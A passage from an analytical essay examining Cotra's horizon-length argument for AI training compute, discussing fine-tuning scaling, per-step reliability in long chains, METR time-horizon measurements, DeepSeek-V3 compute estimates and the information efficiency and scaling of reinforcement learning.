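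Kokotajlo asked in the forum question *How do scaling laws work for fine tuning* whether fine-tuning is like training a model a thousand times smaller, which would need a thousand times fewer samples. He was drawing on a finding that a pretrained model could do well at very different tasks, including some that did not involve text, after researchers changed only 0.1% of its parameters. One reply said the comparison was probably about right. Another noted that the developer still has to run the whole model on every sample, so each sample takes as much compute as before.

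In Kokotajlo's example, cutting the number of samples a thousandfold still leaves 10 billion. If each is a one-hour episode, training on them takes 12 times as much compute as the pretraining in the table. The reduction must therefore be much larger for the pretraining argument to hold, which is plausible only if the model has already learned most of the long task from text.

### What can a model learn from records of long work?

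A model may train on a great deal of long-range data without ever going through a long training episode. A 100,000-word history of a company takes about eight subjective hours to read and might cover thirty years. Suppose the company runs out of money in the last chapter because of loans it took out in the second. A model that links the loans to the shortage will predict the last chapter slightly better, and training corrects its predictions as soon as it reads the words. An agent that learned only from its own experience would have to run the company for thirty years to learn the same thing.

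The model can connect the two chapters only if it can take in enough text at once. GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens was too small for that, but it could have learned the same lesson from a paragraph that summarised the whole story. Developers have since raised the limit. According to *SkyLadder*, a paper on gradually lengthening the passages, they usually pretrain a model on shorter passages and then train it further on longer ones. So even the training on long passages can come in an additional stage after most of the pretraining.

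There is also some theoretical support for learning long tasks from records. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a learner that imitates an expert by minimising log loss, the same measure of error that developers use in pretraining. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner satisfies

**D² ≤ 2 × ln(|Π| / δ) / n**

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner considers, and D² measures how much its behaviour over a whole attempt differs from the expert's. The length of the task does not appear. With a million possible strategies and δ at 1%, about 3,700 demonstrations bring the bound down to 0.01, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

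This result applies to an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Longer demonstrations take more compute to process, even if the learner doesn't need more of them. A neural network can also represent far more than a million strategies. The logarithm of the number of strategies is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the bound doesn't show that a brain-sized model could learn a job from a few thousand examples. For that, pretraining would first have to rule out nearly all the strategies that make no sense.

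In practice, text leaves out much of how people do long tasks. A scientific paper describes the experiment that succeeded, but usually includes little about the months of failed attempts or how the researchers decided to give up on an idea. The theorem assumes that the learner sees every action the expert took. A model that reads only the published paper has to infer most of those actions, and it may learn what good research looks like without learning how to do it.

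A model trained by imitation may also be no better than the people it imitates. If it predicts their text perfectly, it will reproduce their mistakes as well as their skill, and the theorem guarantees only that the learner will be close to the expert. This is less of a problem for one of Cotra's two scenarios, which needs only many copies of a model that works about as well as a competent person. The model could also combine knowledge from many writers that no single one of them has. But Cotra's other scenario requires research in new fields, where there may be no experts to imitate.

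### How does reliability at each step affect the length of a task?

A model can also do a long task as a chain of short steps, writing down intermediate results as it goes. Cotra suggested this as one way to shorten horizons. How long a chain the model can complete depends on how reliable it is at each step.

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

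**n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)**

If p is 0.99, n is about 69 steps, and if p is 0.999, n is about 693. Improving accuracy at each step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the task a model can complete ten times longer, and the developer could achieve this by training only on single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress on short tasks can appear to slow while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

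However, going from 0.99 to 0.999 means eliminating nine errors out of ten, which may take a lot of compute. At high reliability, doubling the length of a chain requires halving the error rate. If each halving takes twice as much compute, a chain 1,000 times longer takes about 1,000 times as much, as in Cotra's formula. If each halving takes ten times as much, that chain takes about 10^10 times as much. Long tasks therefore require little extra compute only if errors fall quickly as compute grows.

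### An experiment on long chains

Sinha and colleagues tested how models handle long chains of steps, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

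All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, the largest Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that is equivalent to a constant reliability of about 95.5% per turn, much lower than its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. This supports the idea that more pretraining can lengthen the tasks a model can do, but the test included at most four sizes from any one family, which is too few to fit a scaling law.

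Reliability fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes led them to make more. Sinha and colleagues showed this by replacing the earlier answers in a conversation with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point, but larger models were no less affected by earlier errors. A model that learns to predict the most likely next word may predict more mistakes when the preceding text is full of them.

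Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have benefited from starting each turn without their earlier reasoning in their context.

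Reasoning made an even larger difference when the models had to process many words in a single turn. The table shows the longest list that several leading 2025 models could each add up with at least 80% accuracy, and the reliability per step this implies if errors are independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
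| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not complete more than six steps without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of that model, completed more than 100. Breaking a task into written steps therefore helps a great deal, as the pretraining argument suggests. But the models that did this best had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their performance can't be due to next-word prediction alone.

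### Can training on short problems teach longer ones?

Both sides of the debate expect pretrained models to become very good at short tasks, so better evidence would be a model that learned on short tasks and then did much longer ones with little extra training. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this by chaining school mathematics problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the amount someone still needs to save for the wallet determines the length of a letter.

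The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only if the final answer was right. The model began with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps at each length. For comparison, they trained another copy on single problems only, using the same amount of compute.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of 1 to 5 | Expected after chain training if errors were independent |
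|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 29.8% |

Training on chains helped much more than training on single problems. The model also improved on lengths it had never practised, although it still solved only about one in 45 chains of eight problems. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, training on chains raised its score from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems raised it to 6.9%. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but its geometry score fell slightly.

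The order of training mattered. When a copy trained only on chains of five, its score on them fell from 3.6% to 1.5%, because it rarely reached a correct final answer and so had little to learn from. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if the model trains directly on the full length, but only polynomially if it masters each length before moving on to the next. A developer can thus avoid the exponential growth by starting with short chains, but still has to include longer ones.

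These results are also the clearest evidence against the independence assumption. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of the pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Some of the gap may come from the altered numbers, which could make the second problem harder than the original. Motwani and colleagues think that long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of earlier results, which a model doesn't learn from single problems. After training on chains, the gap was smaller for pairs but still very large for longer chains.

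Two experiments from 2026 got different results on how well such training transfers to longer tasks. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which found that length alone could make training unstable, also reports that models trained on shortened tasks did better on longer versions than models trained without shortening. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a small Qwen model learned from examples to do four-step tasks perfectly, but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones.

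The second result is roughly what independent errors would produce on steps beyond the length the model had practised. Given the correct earlier steps, the model chose the right action 68.8% of the time after the fourth step of an eight-step task. At that rate, it would get all four remaining steps right 22% of the time. In the sixteen-step tasks, its accuracy after the fourth step was only 50.4%, so it would almost never get all twelve remaining steps right. Perfect performance on short tasks was therefore a poor guide to how reliable the model would be later in a longer one. Training directly on the longer tasks improved the results.

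### How do these chains differ from months of research?

Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan, and Motwani and colleagues listed the problems in the order the model had to solve them. In a research project that takes months, though, much of the difficulty is deciding what to do next, and there may be no correct answer to check an early decision against. A model could become extremely reliable at carrying out instructions and still choose a poor research question.

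Mistakes can also matter less in real projects than in the chains because, as Gwern pointed out, real projects leave time to correct them. Neither the formula for n nor the way Sinha and colleagues score their task accounts for this. Assuming independence can therefore make a model look worse than it is if it tends to catch its mistakes, or better than it is if its mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes.

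Dividing a task into short pieces can also remove information a model needs to do it well. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives simple examples in which an algorithm that learns from shortened records cannot find the best strategy, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model. One cause is that an action's consequences can come after the shortened record ends. If a programmer skips a test to finish sooner and the program fails three months later, someone who sees only the day the test was skipped will conclude that skipping it was a good idea. A language model may have learned otherwise from accounts of such failures, but only if someone wrote about them.

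Long projects are also more likely to run into rare problems. If something has a 1% chance of going wrong each day, it will affect 1% of day-long training episodes but about 60% of 90-day projects. A model trained on single days would get little practice at recovering from it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer. Without one, nobody can calculate how well a model will do on a three-month project from how well it does on a chain of five school problems or 2,000 additions.

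Developers who want models to do very long tasks still train them on long attempts, though they may not need many. *KLong* (2026) describes an open model trained for work such as reproducing the results of research papers. Its developers collected thousands of long attempts by a stronger model, cut them into overlapping pieces and fine-tuned their own model on the pieces. They then used reinforcement learning, extending the time limits in stages. Even 10,000 attempts of ten subjective hours each would add only about 0.01% to the pretraining in the earlier example. But KLong's attempts came from a model that could already do much of the work, so they don't show how many the first model to do such work would need.

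## Do today's long-task abilities refute the long-horizon estimates?

By November 2026, the best public AI models succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If effective horizon length (H) were also 27 hours, Cotra's formula would require about 100,000 times as much training compute as it does for feedback every second. A training run that cost $100 million would have cost about $10 trillion.

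These models therefore show that H is not simply the length of the task, but Cotra did not think it was, even for customer-service calls. Her argument for horizons of months or years is about learning unfamiliar work, which METR's tasks test only a little.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to infer from scores on most benchmarks what a model can do in the real world.

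METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. If METR has no successful human time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

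Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

**p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours. It succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

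That is a very gradual decline. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its chance would be only 25% on a 24-hour task, but 93% on a task of a little over an hour.

The decline is gradual partly because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person is therefore a weak predictor of whether a particular model can do it.

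The time horizon also differs from the time a model spends working, since METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it measure the resources used in training, since METR measures it only after training has finished. In a later METR piece on the time horizon's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors mentions the argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If H were the same quantity, training this AI would, by this argument, take infinite compute.

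### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any public model was about an hour. GPT-5 roughly doubled that in the summer, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026. In May 2026 METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours from its tasks were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

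Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every six or seven months in the long-run trend. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, though this comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

The individual estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, Cotra (2026) noted that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had few long tasks, even after METR (2026) increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For many of these, researchers had guessed how long humans would take rather than measuring it.

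An analysis for METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. It also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and the analysis attributes the drop to the large effect a few tasks can have on the result.

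The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the human times in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals.

An error of a factor of two or three in the time horizon would barely affect the comparison with effective horizon length. Cotra's medium range spans a factor of 1,000, and 27 hours is nearly 100,000 times as long as one second.

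A more relevant criticism is that the same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

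Gwern doubts that the length of a task is linked to how hard it is for AI. This looks right for tasks of a few minutes, but less so for tasks of several hours. However, a longer task can be harder for a finished model without requiring proportionally more training, and we can't tell from finished models' results how much training each length requires.

### How much compute would the formula have required?

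A rough check is possible for a model whose size and training data are public. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is one of the open-weight models METR has measured. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token.

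The calculation assumes that H equals the model's time horizon, which is the assumption being tested. The best public model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, so an hour is generous for DeepSeek-V3 and ten minutes is more cautious. The table uses Cotra's values for K and α and counts each token as 0.3 subjective seconds.

| Assumed H | Compute required, counting all 671 billion parameters | Compute required, counting the 37 billion active ones |
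|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Ten minutes | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One hour | 1 × 10^28 FLOP | 1 × 10^27 FLOP |

There are two columns because Cotra's formula doesn't specify which parameters to count. Cotra mentioned that designers could build models that use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, but she fitted her estimates to more conventional networks.

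With a horizon of ten minutes, the formula requires 65 to 660 times as much compute as DeepSeek used, and with a horizon of one hour, 390 to 4,000 times as much. The formula matches the actual training run with a horizon of about one second if all the parameters count, or about nine seconds if only the active ones do. Both values are near the bottom of Cotra's short range.

The calculation shows that a developer can produce a model that does tasks lasting many minutes with far less compute than the formula predicts for training on tasks of that length. It would be circular to conclude that the true horizon of DeepSeek-V3's tasks is one to nine seconds, because the model spent nearly all of its training predicting the next token and its average horizon was therefore bound to be short.

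Someone who thinks H is a property of the task could reply, as Shah did about GPT-3, that the training text also contains many long stretches. DeepSeek-V3's training text contains about seven billion stretches of ten subjective minutes. By the formula, that is enough to train a network with about 200 million parameters, which might be large enough for the skills specific to ten-minute tasks.

This reply is much harder to believe for longer tasks. The same text contains enough 27-hour stretches to train a network of only about 340,000 parameters, and ten times as much text would raise that to about six million. If a network that small can't hold the skills specific to day-long software projects, the pretraining argument holds for these tasks.

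A defender could also argue that time horizons and training compute have grown at roughly similar rates, consistent with the proportional relationship in Cotra's formula. Time horizons grew by a factor of three to four a year from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. But the formula also requires more compute for larger models, and models grew greatly over this period. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If longer time horizons had required nearly all the growth in compute, almost none would have been left for larger models. Since early 2025, time horizons have also grown faster than Epoch's estimate for compute, by a factor of seven to ten a year.

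### Why can a 27-hour task have a much shorter horizon?

Even in her simple example of customer-service calls, Cotra's best guess for H was substantially shorter than the length of an average call, which she gave as a conservative estimate. Much of the training would go into learning to produce sensible English, which has a horizon closer to one token. The right answer to a customer also usually depends on what the customer has just said, not on how the call will end.

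She also listed coding among the work that short-horizon models could do. She suggested that developers could reward a model when its code ran without errors, passed its tests or got good ratings from a reviewer. Altogether, she thought short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of all economically valuable work. So software was one of the areas where her report gave the least reason to expect slow progress.

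However, her coding examples were modest tasks, such as completing a line as a programmer types, catching mistakes and writing routine code. A model that works through a project lasting more than a day has gone well beyond these. So the evidence counts in favour of short-horizon training, even if it doesn't contradict what she wrote about software.

Such progress may have been possible mainly because a task can take a long time and still give feedback quickly. A programmer can change a line, run the program and see what happens. If there is a useful check for every ten minutes of human work, a 27-hour task contains about 160 of them. A trained model can use these checks to correct its work, and a developer can use them as rewards during training. Running a company for 27 hours might produce no comparable check.

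This is close to the objection that a long task is a collection of short ones. METR rules out the simplest version. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them at once. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. But METR's rule still allows tasks that can't be split among many workers and yet may consist of short steps that one worker takes in order, so a model could do well by being reliable at each step and keeping good notes.

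METR's tasks also leave out much of the learning Cotra was concerned with. They are self-contained, so that people and models can start without knowing the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and notes that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Real jobs depend heavily on knowledge of things like earlier conversations and the existing code.

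In one of Cotra's scenarios, a transformative model must learn each new job about as fast as a human recruit. Learning a job mostly means acquiring the kind of knowledge that METR's tasks are designed not to require. Debugging a complex system does require some learning, so a longer time horizon is also weak evidence of this ability. But a model with a time horizon of several weeks could still learn an unfamiliar job much more slowly than a person.

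It is also unclear what much longer time horizons would mean. An article written for METR on the measure's limitations raises the question of whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no feedback at all. METR's tasks can't distinguish the two, because none of them involved interacting with a person. The distinction is crucial for H, since an employee whose manager comments every week gets feedback far more often than one who learns only from the final outcome.

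### Work that nobody can check quickly

METR's November update also included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

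Results from real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred each model's time horizon from its score on a general index of capabilities instead of using METR's measurements, which may explain some of the gap. But METR itself found that models do much worse when people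 judge the whole result than when a program checks it, and that they do worse on messier tasks.

The long-horizon view can explain part of this. Cotra's definition of H accounts for noisy, biased or rare feedback as well as late feedback. It may take months to find out whether a new test of AI systems is useful, and experts may disagree even then. Choosing a research direction is similar. If H is long for this sort of work, the work should be among the last things models learn, as it has been so far.

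The philosophical arguments are harder to explain in this way. Scoring an argument is a short task, and a model can read one in seconds. The task seems hard because it lacks a clear standard rather than because of any delay. This might still give it a long H under Cotra's broad definition, but it doesn't support her use of generation lengths as a default. A model might learn to judge arguments better from better raters, without spending years on any task.

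Another, simpler explanation for the pattern may be that models are good at checkable work because they have had so much practice at it. Developers can turn any task with an automatic check into practice for their models, and according to the METR piece on limitations, they do this extensively. If this explanation is right, the weak results on judgement reflect what developers have found easy to train so far, rather than how much compute the rest would take.

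Differences between domains are at least as large as differences between task lengths. In a follow-up study, METR found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, which is consistent with Gwern's example of fetching coffee. These tasks give quick and obvious feedback, and the author attributes the shortfalls to problems such as poor perception.

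A single training run can therefore produce a model with a time horizon of a day for one kind of work and of minutes for another. This is another reason not to infer training compute from a time horizon. It also means that forecasters can't use progress on software to measure progress towards Cotra's transformative model, which would have to cover a wide range of jobs or be exceptionally good at research.

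### The price of learning a new video game

Cotra estimated that training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million. This example is a better test of her argument in one respect, because it concerns the ability to learn something new, which is what she thought long horizons were for. Training such a model would also be far cheaper than training a transformative one.

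With a horizon of one subjective hour, Cotra's 3-billion-parameter model would need about 65 billion samples, or more than seven million subjective years of play. A developer would also need a huge variety of games, because a model that practised only a few could memorise them instead of learning how to learn. Cotra's estimate includes the compute for this play but not the work of creating the games.

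The compute is no longer a serious obstacle. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. At the same price per operation, 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $34 million. Since 2023, leading companies have used more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP on single language models.

But those models don't directly test the prediction. They learned mainly by predicting text, not by playing billions of hour-long games, and they have far more parameters than the model Cotra described. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 200 times as many, though it does a similar amount of computation per subjective second (about 2.5 × 10^11 operations, compared with 10^11 for Cotra's model).

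Some results would be more informative than others. If a language model trained on less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with little or no practice at games, could learn new games as quickly as people do, Cotra's hour-long horizon would have been unnecessary for this task. That would be strong evidence that training on short predictions can teach a model to learn efficiently, which is the central point of disagreement about the higher-compute anchors.

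If models trained on far more compute still learned new games slowly, that would not refute the formula, because they would not have had the training it describes. It would count against the pretraining argument, but only if the models could see the games properly. A model may fail only because it has trouble reading the screen, so a fair test would give it the positions of objects directly, as Park and colleagues did with their simulated robots. The test would also have to measure how long the model needed to play, since a model that masters a game after a thousand hours has not matched a person who does so in an afternoon.

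## Does reinforcement learning bring the cost of long horizons back?

The pretraining argument depends on the assumption that training on long tasks requires little compute beyond next-word prediction. This was plausible for GPT-3. Since 2024, however, developers have used large amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models, in which a model may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens before receiving feedback on whether it succeeded. This is much closer to the training Cotra had in mind and is the best reason to keep horizon length in the formula.

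Reinforcement learning is no longer a negligible part of training, and longer episodes make it less efficient. But most published figures put its compute between a few per cent of pretraining compute and about the same amount, which would at most double the total. Cotra's medium anchor requires a thousand times as much compute as her short one.

### One bit per episode

Suppose a model attempts a task and learns only whether it passed. If it passes with probability p, the result contains on average at most

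**−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when p is one half. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer attempt spreads the same bit over more tokens.

In next-token prediction, the model gets feedback on every token. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates that each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, enough to pick out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. For most of training the figure is nearer 3 bits, because the model can already guess a lot about what comes next. The table uses 3 bits and counts a token as 0.3 subjective seconds.

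| Tokens in the episode | Subjective time | Information from predicting each token | Information from one pass-or-fail result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 3,000 bits | At most 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 50 minutes | 30,000 bits | At most 1 bit |
| 1 million | 3.5 days | 3 million bits | At most 1 bit |

If learning a skill took a fixed number of bits, the compute needed would grow in proportion to episode length, as in Cotra's formula. Episodes of 10,000 and 1 million tokens both fall in her medium range.

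Ord based the longer episodes on what models were doing in 2025. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and an updated version used 23,000. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, he guessed that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million output tokens. That is 83 subjective hours, or 55 times as long as a person takes. So the time a task takes a person can greatly understate the horizon of reinforcement learning on it, at least for a model that thinks at such length.

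### How many bits does a new skill take?

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10^13 tokens and then uses the same amount of compute on million-token episodes. That is enough for about 10 million episodes, which provide at most 10 million bits, compared with about 30 trillion from pretraining. This would be far too little information if reinforcement learning had to teach the model everything.

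Ord gives several reasons to be cautious about such ratios. They are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the information it receives. A developer can also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also much more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters.

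The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this last point into a full reply. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. With 768 attempts per step, a typical batch in one large study, ten steps provide fewer than 8,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. The essay explains that pretraining mostly teaches a model things unrelated to the task, whereas every bit of a pass-or-fail reward concerns success at the task.

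One comparison in the essay supports this explanation. Fine-tuning a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token provides far more bits from the same kind of data, yet it works less well than reinforcement learning. The author labels the essay speculative and gives no measurements. But if the comparison is right, counting bits is a poor way to predict how many episodes a model needs.

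By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning can make a small, precise change to a model that already nearly has the skill, but it can't teach language from scratch. The compute that a long horizon adds therefore depends on how much the model still has to learn after pretraining. If a task needs 10,000 useful bits, training on million-token episodes adds 0.1% to the pretraining compute in the example. If it needs 100 million, that training takes ten times as much compute as pretraining did.

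Ord suspects that the shortage of information will mainly reduce the breadth of what models learn. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but learning one Atari game usually made it harder for a system to learn another. Pretraining on text, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects their developers had never thought about. A transformative model has to do a wide range of jobs, and if each job needs its own reinforcement learning, a small amount of compute per job could add up to a large total.

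### Does more reinforcement learning keep paying off?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each AIME problem raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart is fairly consistent with this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase across o1 and o3.

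He then converted this into pretraining compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them by Villalobos and a colleague, suggest that matching the gain from one such step would take 1,000 times as much compute when the model is used. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as that, Ord concluded that it would take a million times as much compute. Developers had already made an increase of about that size by late 2025, and it had at most doubled the total cost of training because they had started from almost nothing. Another such increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

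A reader whom Ord calls Jacob pointed out in the comments on *How well does RL scale*, the forum version of the paper, that low information per episode can't explain these results by itself. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient at every stage, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope. The curve flattens only if efficiency falls during training.

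Longer episodes would have this effect. Ord replied that R1's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps n, total compute grows as n², so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. More generally, if length grows as n^k, compute grows as n^(k+1). Ord and Jacob agreed that linear growth could make the scaling exponent worse by a factor of two, but not by the factor of three implied by Ord's figures. Jacob guessed that the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much.

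This exchange is the best evidence here for a horizon effect in real language-model training. It also suggests that developers can reduce this effect by limiting how long episodes become.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) urges caution about the 10,000-fold figure, because it rests on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts and better algorithms can make the slope much steeper. The article accepts that most gains from reinforcement learning come from letting models use longer outputs, which users pay for every time. But it notes that some of the tasks this makes possible were out of reach before, however much compute a user spent on each attempt, so Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to them.

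Progress since then hasn't shown the slowdown expected from diminishing returns. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found steady progress in 2025 but no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning, and predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days. METR estimated in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 110 days. Some of this progress may come from higher spending on each attempt, as Ord expected.

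### A scaling study with a ceiling

The largest public study of the question is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, including a single run of 100,000. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that software could check, and tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

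**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the best method. At that value, the model makes 90% of the possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times, so further training on the same problems adds almost nothing.

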